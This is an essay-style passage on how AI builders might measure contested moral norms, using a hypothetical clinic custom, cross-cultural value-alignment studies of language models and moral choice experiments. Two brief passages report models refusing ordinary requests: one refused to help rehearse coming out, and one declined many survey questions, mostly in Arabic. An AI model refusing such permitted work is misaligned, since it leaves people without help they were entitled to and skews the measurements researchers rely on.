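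The political theorist Seyla Benhabib argues more generally in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that people inside a culture experience it as a set of stories that they argue over and retell. She says outsiders, together with local elites, tend to describe it as a single whole because this makes it easier to understand and control. If she is right, a builder who asks for "the values of this community" has already adopted the outsiders' view. Benhabib would let groups keep their own customs if, among other conditions, members have equal rights and are free to leave. She also argues that birth should not automatically determine which group a person belongs to.

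Narayan and Benhabib establish that the absence of objections from an official account proves little, particularly if the people most likely to object did not help write it. In the clinic's town, where men write 85% of the texts, a complaint like the one Narayan heard from her mother would probably not reach the training data. But neither argument shows that every norm is in dispute. Members of a culture may quarrel about marriage and agree completely about feeding guests, and a machine that treated both as equally uncertain would also misrepresent them.

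### Accepting what one cannot change

Asking the people whom a norm burdens may not reveal an objection either, because they may have come to accept it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives the standard account of adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get without the person noticing. The title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen found a case in a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only about one in forty widows did, even though widows were a notoriously deprived group. The widows had probably learned to expect so little that poor health did not seem worth complaining about.

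A woman who falsifies her preference would tell the truth in an anonymous ballot, but one whose preference has adapted would still sincerely approve of the norm. Privacy therefore solves only the problem of falsification. The girl in the first section, who comes to approve of a rule that daughters do not inherit, has an adaptive preference.

This diagnosis can be insulting because it invites outsiders to dismiss what people say about their own lives, and outsiders are likely to apply it mostly to poor women in other countries. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Narayan objects to treating such women either as dupes who cannot see their situation or as prisoners who merely submit to it. Her example is the Pirzada women of Delhi, who live in a Sufi community and veil outside the home. They complain that the veil is hot and awkward and that seclusion has limited their education, but they also value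 veiling as a mark of modesty and standing. In Narayan's view, they are choosing a bundle of things they want and things they put up with, much as other people do when they take a job. If a dataset records only that a woman "accepts the veil", it omits her complaints. Deleting that record as adaptive would also remove the evidence that she values veiling.

Dismissing approval as adaptation would do obvious damage in the clinic example. Suppose a builder decides that the 150 women who approve of the husband-first custom have adapted to it, and removes their votes. The only women's votes left are those that do not support the custom, so the builder has in effect counted women's judgments only when they match his own. Men also grew up with the custom, which favours them, so a builder who discounts only the women's approval treats men as the more reliable judges.

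Serene Khader (2011) gives a more careful account, in which a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. This doesn't imply that the person is confused or unable to choose. Khader treats the suspicion of adaptation as a reason to talk with people and improve their options, not to overrule them. That is good advice for an aid worker who can return next month, but it gives a builder no way to tell from a finished dataset which of the 150 approvals people would still give if they had better options.

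### Three measurements of one custom

The three sources available in the clinic's town give different levels of support for the same norm.

| Source | Calculation | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Share of families that tell the husband first | 90% |
| Local texts | 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 30% | 55.5% |
| Anonymous ballot | (300 + 150) / 1,000 | 45% |

The figure for texts is based on the assumption that male and female writers hold the same range of views as other men and women, and that they write what they think. If half of the writers who do not approve of the custom defended it to avoid trouble with their neighbours, support in the texts would rise to 55.5% + 0.5 × 44.5%, or about 78%. Texts can therefore overstate support because their writers are not representative of the population and because some writers hide their disapproval.

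Conduct and the ballot differ so much here that compliance reveals little about approval. Suppose the town has 500 married couples and 450 of them follow the custom, but only 150 women approve of it. Even if all 150 live in families that follow the custom, the other 300 wives in such families comply without approving. A machine that treated compliance as approval would therefore wrongly count at least two-thirds of the compliant wives as supporters.

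The choice of source also decides whether the custom meets Donaldson and Dunfee's first condition, that most members approve. Most do according to the texts, but not according to the ballot. The ballot is the best measure of approval because everyone takes part and nobody has to fear the neighbours, but it can't show whether the 150 women who approve ever had a chance to refuse.

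## Whose moral views do current language models reproduce?

The best-known real counterpart to the clinic's anonymous ballot is the World Values Survey. Its interviewers have asked people around the world the same questions about religion, family, work and politics, most recently between 2017 and 2022. Critics could identify Delphi's cultural base because its annotators were a known group, but nobody can list everyone who wrote the text used to train a current language model. Researchers therefore ask the model survey questions and see which populations give similar answers.

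### The distance between a model and a country

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, used a typical version of this method. They gave a model a question with a list of permitted answers, then compared its choice with the shares of people in a country who had chosen each answer. For answers that form a scale, they used the normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to reach the model's. If the scale has *k* options, *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*, and *m* is the model's choice, then

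distance = Σ *p*ᵢ × |*i* − *m*| / (*k* − 1)

Suppose that in one country 10% of people strongly agree that a wife should obey her husband, 20% agree, 40% disagree and 30% strongly disagree. A model that answers "agree" is one step from the people who strongly agree and those who disagree, and two steps from those who strongly disagree, so its distance is (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.60)/3, or about 0.37. If naming the country changes the model's answer to "disagree", the distance falls to (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30)/3, or about 0.23.

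"Disagree" is the best single answer here, but its distance is still not zero, because no single answer can match people who disagree with one another. If half the country strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, every answer would be 0.5 away, and researchers couldn't tell from the distance which side the model had taken. This measure is therefore least informative about the most contested norms. Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting many answers from a model and comparing their distribution with that of people's answers.

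### Early evidence of a Western skew

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2021 in which GPT-3 summarised texts from several cultures. OpenAI had not yet trained the model extensively to behave as an assistant. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism into dating advice. They stayed closer to the original when many countries had negotiated the text, as with United Nations documents. More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English. The researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, so these cases illustrate a skew but do not measure its size.

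According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Atari and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,000 answers from GPT-3.5 to each of a set of World Values Survey questions in *Which Humans?* and compared them with human answers from 65 nations. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Durmus and colleagues (2023) combined World Values Survey and Pew questions and found that default answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking a model for another country's view changed its answers but could also produce stereotyped justifications.

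Tao and colleagues (2024) tested five GPT models and found that all of them expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a nationality in the prompt brought the later versions closer to the values of 71–81% of countries but did not remove the Western default.

### Does the skew persist in recent models?

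In 2025, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* still found that models aligned well with only a few countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which positions countries by how traditional or secular their people's values are and how much their people value self-expression over security. When prompted to answer as a "typical person", the models landed among the Catholic countries of Europe.

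Wedgwood and colleagues tested four more recent models on 101 questions and 13 combinations of language and country. They asked every question first in English without naming a country, then in the local language, either with no other change or with one of three additions: the user's country, an instruction to answer as if from that country, or a request to predict how someone from there would answer. The table gives the average reduction in distance between the models' answers and people's answers, so a negative number means the model moved further away.

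| Model | Local language only | User's country given | Answering as a national | Predicting a national's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so even the largest improvement removed only about a fifth of the distance. Part of the remaining distance reflects disagreement among the people surveyed, because a single answer cannot match all of their views.

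Predictions helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and on questions about religion. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen's predictions moved away from people's answers. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models' default answers are already close to those of people in these three countries, so little adjustment is needed. This is only indirect evidence of a Western default, because the models may instead be poor at predicting small differences between similar countries. The models predicted answers about religion better than answers about trust in institutions, and GPT-5.4 did not predict the unusually high trust that people in China report.

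In all 13 combinations, GPT-5.4 and Gemini came closer to people's answers when asked to predict what a national would say than when asked to answer as one. The models had learned more about these populations than their answers as nationals reflected, so a lack of information does not fully explain the skew.

Building a model for a particular region does not guarantee a better result. Jais, an Arabic model with 8 billion parameters, moved 0.022 further from respondents in three Arab countries when it made predictions, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer. Jais is presumably much smaller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its Arabic training.

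### Which people within the country?

A language model could reproduce the average view in every country and still miss most of the variation in people's political views. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) estimated the views of 1.14 million people and found that 76% of the variation in social liberalism and 88% of the variation in economic views lies within countries. Both figures allow for measurement error and differences between survey programmes.

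Suppose a model answers as a resident of the clinic's town and says that it does not approve of the husband-first custom. On a yes/no question, the distance is the share of people who gave the other answer, so the model is 0.45 from the town as a whole, 0.60 from the men and 0.30 from the women. A benchmark that published only the town-wide figure would not show that the model had taken the women's majority view.

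Simulating many residents does not solve this by itself. If 60% of men and 30% of women approve, a simulated ballot that reverses those figures still produces the correct total of 45%. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) checked for such errors. Its method, which generates several perspectives within each demographic group instead of one, reduced the error by 32.9% for countries and 29.9% for the subgroups that the researchers could check. The improvement therefore did not come merely from opposite errors cancelling out.

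Models also tend to produce too little disagreement. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, the models' answers were much more concentrated than those of the people they were supposed to represent. A user who asks for a nation's view of a disputed norm may get one opinion and assume the matter is settled. The survey answers are only indirect evidence of this, because a model that must pick an option can't describe the dispute, even if it could do so in conversation.

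Some of the flattening of differences between people comes from the researchers' prompts. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) described each simulated person by age, sex and political position, with little else about their lives. A model that always gives the same output for the same input will therefore give the same answer to a question for everyone with the same profile, even though real people who share a profile can disagree.

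*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) measured how much demographic groups within each country differed and found no consistent relationship between those differences and how accurately models simulated the country. None of these studies establishes whose views a model reproduces when it answers as someone from a country where, for example, men and women disagree.

### Disagreement among the people who supply the data

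Similar disagreements affect the labels that companies use to train safety filters. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reported on 4,309 people in 21 countries who each rated the offensiveness of 40 social media comments and completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

Regions differed in how offensive people found the comments, even after accounting for gender, age and social status. Giving raters a definition of offensiveness did not remove the differences. But raters' individual moral values, especially their concern for care and purity, mattered far more than their region. Recruiting raters from more countries would therefore not be enough if those who signed up in each country shared a similar moral outlook. A popular dataset of toxic comments also agreed better with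 raters from some regions, and with raters who held certain moral values, than with others.

These results probably don't reflect the typical amount of disagreement. The researchers chose half the comments because earlier annotators were likely to have disagreed about them. All the raters were fluent in English, which may have made the countries look more alike than they are.

People also disagree about how an assistant should behave. The PRISM dataset includes instructions that 1,500 English-speaking online workers wrote for an imaginary AI system. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these instructions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49% of respondents, and no other value reached 25%.

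Even those who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims they thought political correctness suppressed. An assistant that reports the expert consensus on vaccines would satisfy the first group but might look censored to the last.

About 11% of respondents mentioned safety restrictions. Of these, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. One respondent objected to a model that had refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Many people also gave conditional instructions, such as banning abusive language unless a user asked for it.

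Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that ordinary preference training loses these distinctions because people indicate only which of two answers they prefer, and the training combines their choices into one reward. They did not train a model to test this, but Liu and colleagues' experiments, described in the first section, offer some support, since models that answered directly exaggerated the majority in their training data.

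The PRISM percentages are approximate. Two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). A value that someone left out of a few hurried sentences may still matter to them. People's choices can also differ from what they ask for. In a check of 50 PRISM conversations, 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those contained errors. In two cases, the user preferred the option with the most mistakes.

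### How much do survey answers reveal about a model?

A model's apparent values depend partly on the words used in the question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave ten models questions on six political topics, using terms favoured by one side or the other. "Undocumented" and "illegal" immigrants are a familiar example of such terms. Changing the terms shifted the models' average position by 0.91 to 0.97 points on the study's scale in multiple-choice answers, depending on the country, but by only 0.55 to 0.58 points in open-text answers. Multiple-choice surveys, the usual format, may therefore exaggerate how easily a model changes its position.

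Refusals are another difficulty with forced-choice questions. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for predictions, it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions, and most of its refusals came in Arabic. The published distance covers only the questions it answered. A model that refuses the most disputed questions can look closer to a population than it would if it answered them all.

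The language of a question has no consistent effect on the views a model expresses. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that the language of the question could steer models towards a country's opinions, but in Wedgwood's tests three of the four models moved slightly away from those opinions when only the language changed. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested advice instead of survey answers, using ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage. When the user named the same country in both languages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave less individualist advice in the local language than in English, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more individualist advice, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference.

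Jeripity Venkata's main result, that all three models were more individualist than local people, is doubtful. The audit compares the models' advice with five survey items, but Wedgwood's inventory of the same survey lists four of them under different subjects. For example, the audit treats an item about trust in institutions as a measure of attitudes to women's careers. The comparison between languages does not rely on these items, but it does rely on two other language models to score the advice.

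Survey answers may also fail to predict what a model does. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) tested eight models with prompts about countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria. The models reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them, but favoured men when they generated media in local languages. Results differed more between the two kinds of task than between any two models, countries or prompt languages. A developer who relied on the survey would conclude that the model reflected the country's gender roles, and might miss the skew towards men in the stories it generated.

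### Can a model work out a community's rules for itself?

Surveys test what a model has already learned, but a machine that joins an unfamiliar group needs normative competence, the ability to work out from experience which rules the group enforces. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with invented rules that models could not have learned in training, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or replacing "because" with "brimble".

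A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two GPT-5-nano agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The two agents followed a rule that the newcomer had yet to learn, and they replied only "No response" when its messages broke the rule. The newcomer had a reason to learn the rule because the others' reasoning improved its answers. It mostly watched at first, then took part more and more often over 50 questions.

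Remembering past conversations was not enough. Newcomers with only a memory of earlier discussions seldom followed the rule, even when a frontier model powered them, and their accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. The researchers then added a "normative module", a component that studies the conversations and edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They built four versions:

- The first edits a message to resemble the established agents' messages.
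- The second writes down the likely rule and then applies it.
- The third also estimates what each agent believes and expects.
- The fourth compares messages that the group accepted with messages that it ignored.

The modules helped, but success varied with the rule and the model running the module. Gemma 4 31B followed rules 68.5% of the time, Qwen3 8B 35.8% and GPT-5 Nano 34.5%. The average success rate was 60.8% for adding a symbol or fixed phrase, but only 17.2% for using a word an exact number of times. These figures come from the study's analysis by type of rule. Its table of individual rules gives different averages, such as 55% instead of 79% for including a tick mark.

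Wynn and colleagues next gave the established agents personal habits that the group did not enforce. Newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule better copied more of the habits. In one case the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Paying attention to the group's refusals reduced this copying but did not end it.

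Copying a harmless habit might be sensible if it has no downside. To test this, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as starting an answer with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. The models mostly did not copy less, and with Gemma 4 31B both exam accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. The models had apparently learned what members of the group did but not which actions the group required.

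In these experiments every established member obeyed the rule, and none disputed it. A contested norm is harder to infer from punishments, because people who dislike a norm may never punish anyone for following it. If neighbours in the clinic's town shun a nurse who tells a wife her result first, the assistant can infer that some residents enforce the custom, but it would learn nothing about the 550 who keep quiet though they do not approve of it.

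The experiment was also designed to reward conformity. That makes sense for using an emoji, which barely burdens the newcomer and harms nobody, but following the clinic's custom denies the wife a decision about her own medical news. The clinic therefore could not use a high score for normative competence to decide whether its assistant should follow the custom, let alone enforce it.

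## What can be learned by asking people to choose between options?

The 550 residents of the clinic's town who do not approve of the husband-first custom leave few traces in local texts or behaviour, but many might say what they think if asked. An ordinary opinion poll collects such stated preferences, but it usually shows only whether people favour something, not what they would give up for it. To learn how people weigh one moral consideration against another, researchers often use a discrete-choice experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in several ways.

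### How a choice experiment works

The researcher picks attributes that might matter. For the clinic, these could be whether the woman keeps control of her medical news and whether the family is likely to quarrel. The researcher writes pairs of options with different combinations of these attributes and asks each respondent which option the assistant should take. The attributes have to vary independently. If protecting the woman's privacy caused a quarrel in every pair, the researcher could measure only their combined effect, so some pairs must describe a husband who does not mind hearing the news after his wife.

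A logit model turns the choices into weights. It gives each option a score *V*, the sum of the weights of its attributes, and assumes that people choose the option with the higher score more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option A over option B is

*P*(A) = exp(*V*_A) / (exp(*V*_A) + exp(*V*_B))

A program searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

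Suppose that in the clinic's survey, telling the woman first gains 0.7 for privacy and loses 0.5 for family conflict, a total of 0.2. Telling the husband first scores 0. The predicted share choosing "woman first" is then exp(0.2) / (exp(0.2) + exp(0)) = 1.221/2.221, or about 55%. Where the husband does not mind, the loss of 0.5 disappears and the predicted share rises to about 67%, a figure that a simple vote on the custom would not have produced.

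The 55% figure describes the respondents and does not show that they are right. If the two weights had been reversed, only 45% would have chosen "woman first", but that alone would not have weakened the woman's claim to hear her own result.

The figure could also come from either of two very different towns. In one, the custom divides residents, with 55% always choosing "woman first" and 45% always choosing "husband first". In the other, nobody has a settled view of the custom, and every resident picks "woman first" 55% of the time. The clinic would have to ask the same people more than once to find out which town it serves.

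### The Moral Machine

The best-known moral choice experiment is about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by people from 233 countries and territories, collected through a website that opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages.

Each dilemma showed a car whose brakes had failed. It could stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The dilemmas varied nine factors:

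- whether the victims were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

A session had 13 dilemmas. The website drew 12 of them from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

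Awad and colleagues calculated differences in probability rather than logit weights: how much more often visitors spared characters with one attribute than characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scene. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing older ones. Since one side always survived, visitors must have spared the younger side in roughly three-quarters of these choices. Other details, such as who was crossing illegally, also varied, so not every choice to spare the older side came from someone who values the old more.

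The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, but these effects were weaker. Almost half a million visitors answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics divided them into groups with opposite preferences on any of the nine factors.

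The researchers grouped 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each by the similarity of their average preferences, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence, had stronger preferences than the other two for the young, women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. Because a country's average doesn't measure how much its own people disagree, the clusters are better evidence of variation between cultures than of contested norms within them.

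In 2017, a German government ethics commission on automated driving had already taken a different position on one of these questions, proposing that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues, who do not conclude that the commission was wrong, say that policymakers need not follow public opinion but should be ready to explain themselves when a car kills a child. This is a sensible use of the data, since predicting public anger requires only a description of what people think.

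The sample was large but not representative. Visitors chose to take part, and those who answered the personal questions were mostly university-educated men in their twenties and thirties. The website could not reach people without internet access. When the team reweighted the American answers to match the population's sex, age, income and education, only the small preference between passengers and pedestrians changed direction or rank. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics did not greatly distort the American results, but reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. Awad and colleagues warn against treating the answers as settling what societies want, although some members of the team helped to build a voting system for such dilemmas from the same data.

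The format also limited what visitors could express. Every death was certain, and there was never any doubt about who was a doctor or a criminal. Visitors who thought a car should ignore age could not say so directly. They could express that view only by choosing without regard to age across many dilemmas, and in the overall average their answers would just have made the preference for the young look weaker.

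Researchers and the car industry may be asking different questions about self-driving cars. For her dissertation, *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2022), Andreia Martins Martinho Bessa compared research papers on the subject with companies' reports. The papers focused on forced choices between victims, while the companies concentrated on avoiding collisions. The companies did not discuss such dilemmas directly, though some of their remarks hinted at concern about them.

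### Choice models and moral uncertainty

A model with a single set of weights treats the public as one person who is sometimes inconsistent. A latent class model instead assumes that the public consists of a few groups with different weights. The program estimates each group's weights and size together from patterns in the choices, so nobody has to say in advance who belongs to which group.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) fitted models of this kind to people's choices between ethical attributes of AI systems. The researchers chose four classes because four scored better than three or five on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They then wrote a descriptive label for each class. Adding a class for a small group of dissenters may improve the fit too little to offset the penalty, in which case the dissenters look like inconsistent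 members of a larger class.

In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) used latent classes to represent moral uncertainty. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about moral questions rather than about facts, as *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) explains. A doctor can know everything about a patient's condition and still not know whether honesty matters more than kindness. One proposed response is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This means multiplying how good an option is according to each moral theory by one's confidence in that theory, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total.

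Martinho and her co-authors adapted this framework to survey data by representing a society's moral differences as a small number of classes, each with its own moral preferences. They imagined a society in which AI systems choose public policies, and highlighted cases in which a system that was certain of its moral model chose a different policy from one that was uncertain.

This can happen with the clinic's numbers. Suppose the 55% came from two classes of residents: three-quarters who give "woman first" a score of 1, and one-quarter who give it −4, with "husband first" at 0 for both. The logit formula predicts that 73% of the larger class and 2% of the smaller one will choose "woman first", or 55% overall. A machine that fitted one set of weights to everybody would give "woman first" a score of about 0.2 and tell the woman first. If it instead used the class sizes as its confidence in each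 outlook, it would calculate 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.25 and tell the husband first.

This gives an intense minority some influence, which may be fair when a decision matters far more to them than to others. But logit scores also depend on how consistently people choose. People who apply a rule without exception get large weights because their choices are easy to predict, so a score of −4 may reflect firm habits rather than deep concern. Using class sizes as degrees of confidence treats a moral outlook as more likely to be correct because more people hold it, which again infers "ought" from "is".

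### How people decide who should get a kidney

Many more people need a kidney transplant than there are kidneys available, so someone has to decide who gets one first. Several research groups have proposed fitting choice models to the public's moral views and using the models to guide allocation software. The researchers usually assume that each attribute of a patient adds a fixed amount to the patient's score.

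For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should matter, and then chose between two patients in each of three cases. The descriptions covered six attributes: years of life gained, dependants, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The interviewers asked for reasons throughout.

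Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. One reasoned that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. An ordinary logit model that gave such a person a weight of 0.4 per dependant would predict that she chooses a patient with two dependants over an otherwise identical patient with one about 60% of the time, although she is indifferent between them. Other participants counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought that dependants mattered only if the dependants or the patient were young, so the weight they gave to dependants depended on age.

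A modeller can add terms for thresholds and combinations, but has to know which ones to add, and the right ones differed between participants. Most participants said that weighting attributes matched their reasoning well, but they could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much. The precise weights in a choice model therefore come from the statistical method, not from anything respondents could report.

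Four participants changed their minds while talking. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in some of their judgments, and some wanted information that the descriptions left out. If a respondent guesses at the missing information differently on different days, their answers may change even though their moral views have not.

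Twenty people are too few to estimate how common these patterns are. The interviews also record how people justify their choices, which may differ from how they make them. Some participants confused how they themselves decide with the rule they would recommend to a hospital. This matters for moral data because someone may favour parents in a single case and still not want a hospital to do so as policy.

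### Do people give the same answer twice?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same questions up to ten times over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between two kidney patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. They shuffled the order of patients and attributes to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, which used more complicated patient profiles and showed each repeated pair twice per session.

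The stability score is the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more common answer. Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 would be 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, so a score in the eighties shows less consistency than it seems to.

In the second study, stability was about 99% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% on pairs that divided the respondents. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. In one divided pair, 52.9% of answers favoured the same patient. A majority that narrow could disappear if the survey took place on another day.

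People seem to have changed their answers because the choices were close, not because they were careless. A person's answers were less stable when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. On the divided pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. Respondents in the second study also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct it less than 2% of the time.

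The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. But even models trained on an imaginary respondent who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, because each session supplies little data. About half of the disagreement between models of the same person might therefore come from the modelling rather than from the person.

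These results suggest that the clinic's 55% would probably include both settled disagreement and wavering. They also show a problem with the method, because a modeller learns the most about where a person draws the line from close calls, where answers are least reliable. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's choices repeatedly over time, so that a model is more likely to learn deeply held views than passing ones. Repeated sampling works if the changes are random, but some people change their answers because they have reconsidered.

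### Moral change or noise?

In November 2025, much of the same team published a larger study of this problem, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions of 60 choices between kidney patients, now described by eight attributes, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Changes were rarest where one attribute favoured one patient and seven favoured the other.

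The researchers also fitted a logit model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between a person's models tended to be slightly lower when more time had passed between sessions, with a correlation of −0.12. To look for different kinds of change, they split the participants at the median on how stable their repeated answers were, and again on how stable their models were between sessions.

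| Repeated answers | Model across sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on fewer attributes |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They began with more attributes, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many attributes in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many attributes but changed their weights |

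Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question in different ways. But for the people unstable on both measures, errors also increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions tested. Purely random answers would be equally hard to predict early and late, so these people's preferences had probably drifted too.

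Choice data cannot show whether such a drift is worth following. Someone who relies on fewer attributes by the fifth session may have worked out what really matters to her, or may be tired and looking for a shortcut, and the records look the same in both cases. The latest answer from a resident of the clinic's town should count most if she has reconsidered the custom and least if she was tired. Averaging all her answers would be wrong in the first case and reasonable in the second.

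*Moral Change or Noise?* recommends collecting people's reasons along with their choices. This seems especially important for a contested norm, because people who are starting to doubt a custom may look inconsistent for a while, and a method designed to remove noise could discard evidence of their doubts. Reasons would not always distinguish doubt from carelessness, since people can invent a reason for a careless answer. The study covered only days, so it probably missed the slower changes that lead people to reject a norm they grew up with.

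### Choosing on a screen and acting

Even a stable answer may not match what a person would do. Choosing a kidney patient in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that doctors or patients, who have something at stake, might answer differently. The way a dilemma is presented can also matter. In the experiment mentioned earlier, people chose differently in virtual reality than on paper.

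In the Riyadh experiment described earlier, far fewer husbands signed their wives up for a job service than had privately supported women's freedom to work. The two figures measure different things, because a man can think women should be free to work even if he doesn't want his own wife to work, or she doesn't want to. But sign-ups were higher among men who learned how many others agreed with them, so fear of disapproval probably explains some of the gap.

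When people's answers differ from their conduct, the difference alone does not show which is the better guide to their values. A respondent who says he would return a lost wallet, and then keeps one, may have given a flattering answer. A wife who chooses "woman first" in private, and then lets her husband hear first at home, may have answered truthfully and later avoided a quarrel. If the clinic corrected her answer to match her conduct, it would restore the social pressure that the private question was meant to remove.

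A builder who wants to predict behaviour should still test stated choices against real ones. The clinic could compare women's survey answers with what they ask for when a nurse sees them alone. If the two differ, the clinic needs to find out why before it decides which to use.

### What a better survey can and cannot fix

A survey gives the researcher more control over whose views are recorded than texts or behaviour do. Men write 85% of the local texts, but the clinic can invite all 500 women and all 500 men to answer. This advantage depends on the researcher choosing the sample. Participants in the Moral Machine selected themselves, and the millions of answers they gave did not make up for that.

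People who follow a custom reluctantly can say so when their answers are private, but privacy does not always change the result. In the Saudi national survey, support for women's work was almost the same whether or not the method hid each man's answer. The difference may be larger where people expect to be punished for answering candidly, and the clinic could use the same method to check.

Researchers can also use a survey to ask people directly what the assistant *should* do, which is what a builder needs to know. The town's behaviour shows who usually hears first, but a machine has to guess whether people think this is right. Survey questions can also describe situations that have never occurred in the town.

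However, the researcher also decides which answers are possible. The clinic's survey offered only "woman first" and "husband first". Suppose it added "ask her in private whom to tell", and that this option scored 1. The logit formula for three options divides exp(*V*) for each option by the sum over all three:

| Option | *V* | Share with two options | Share with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
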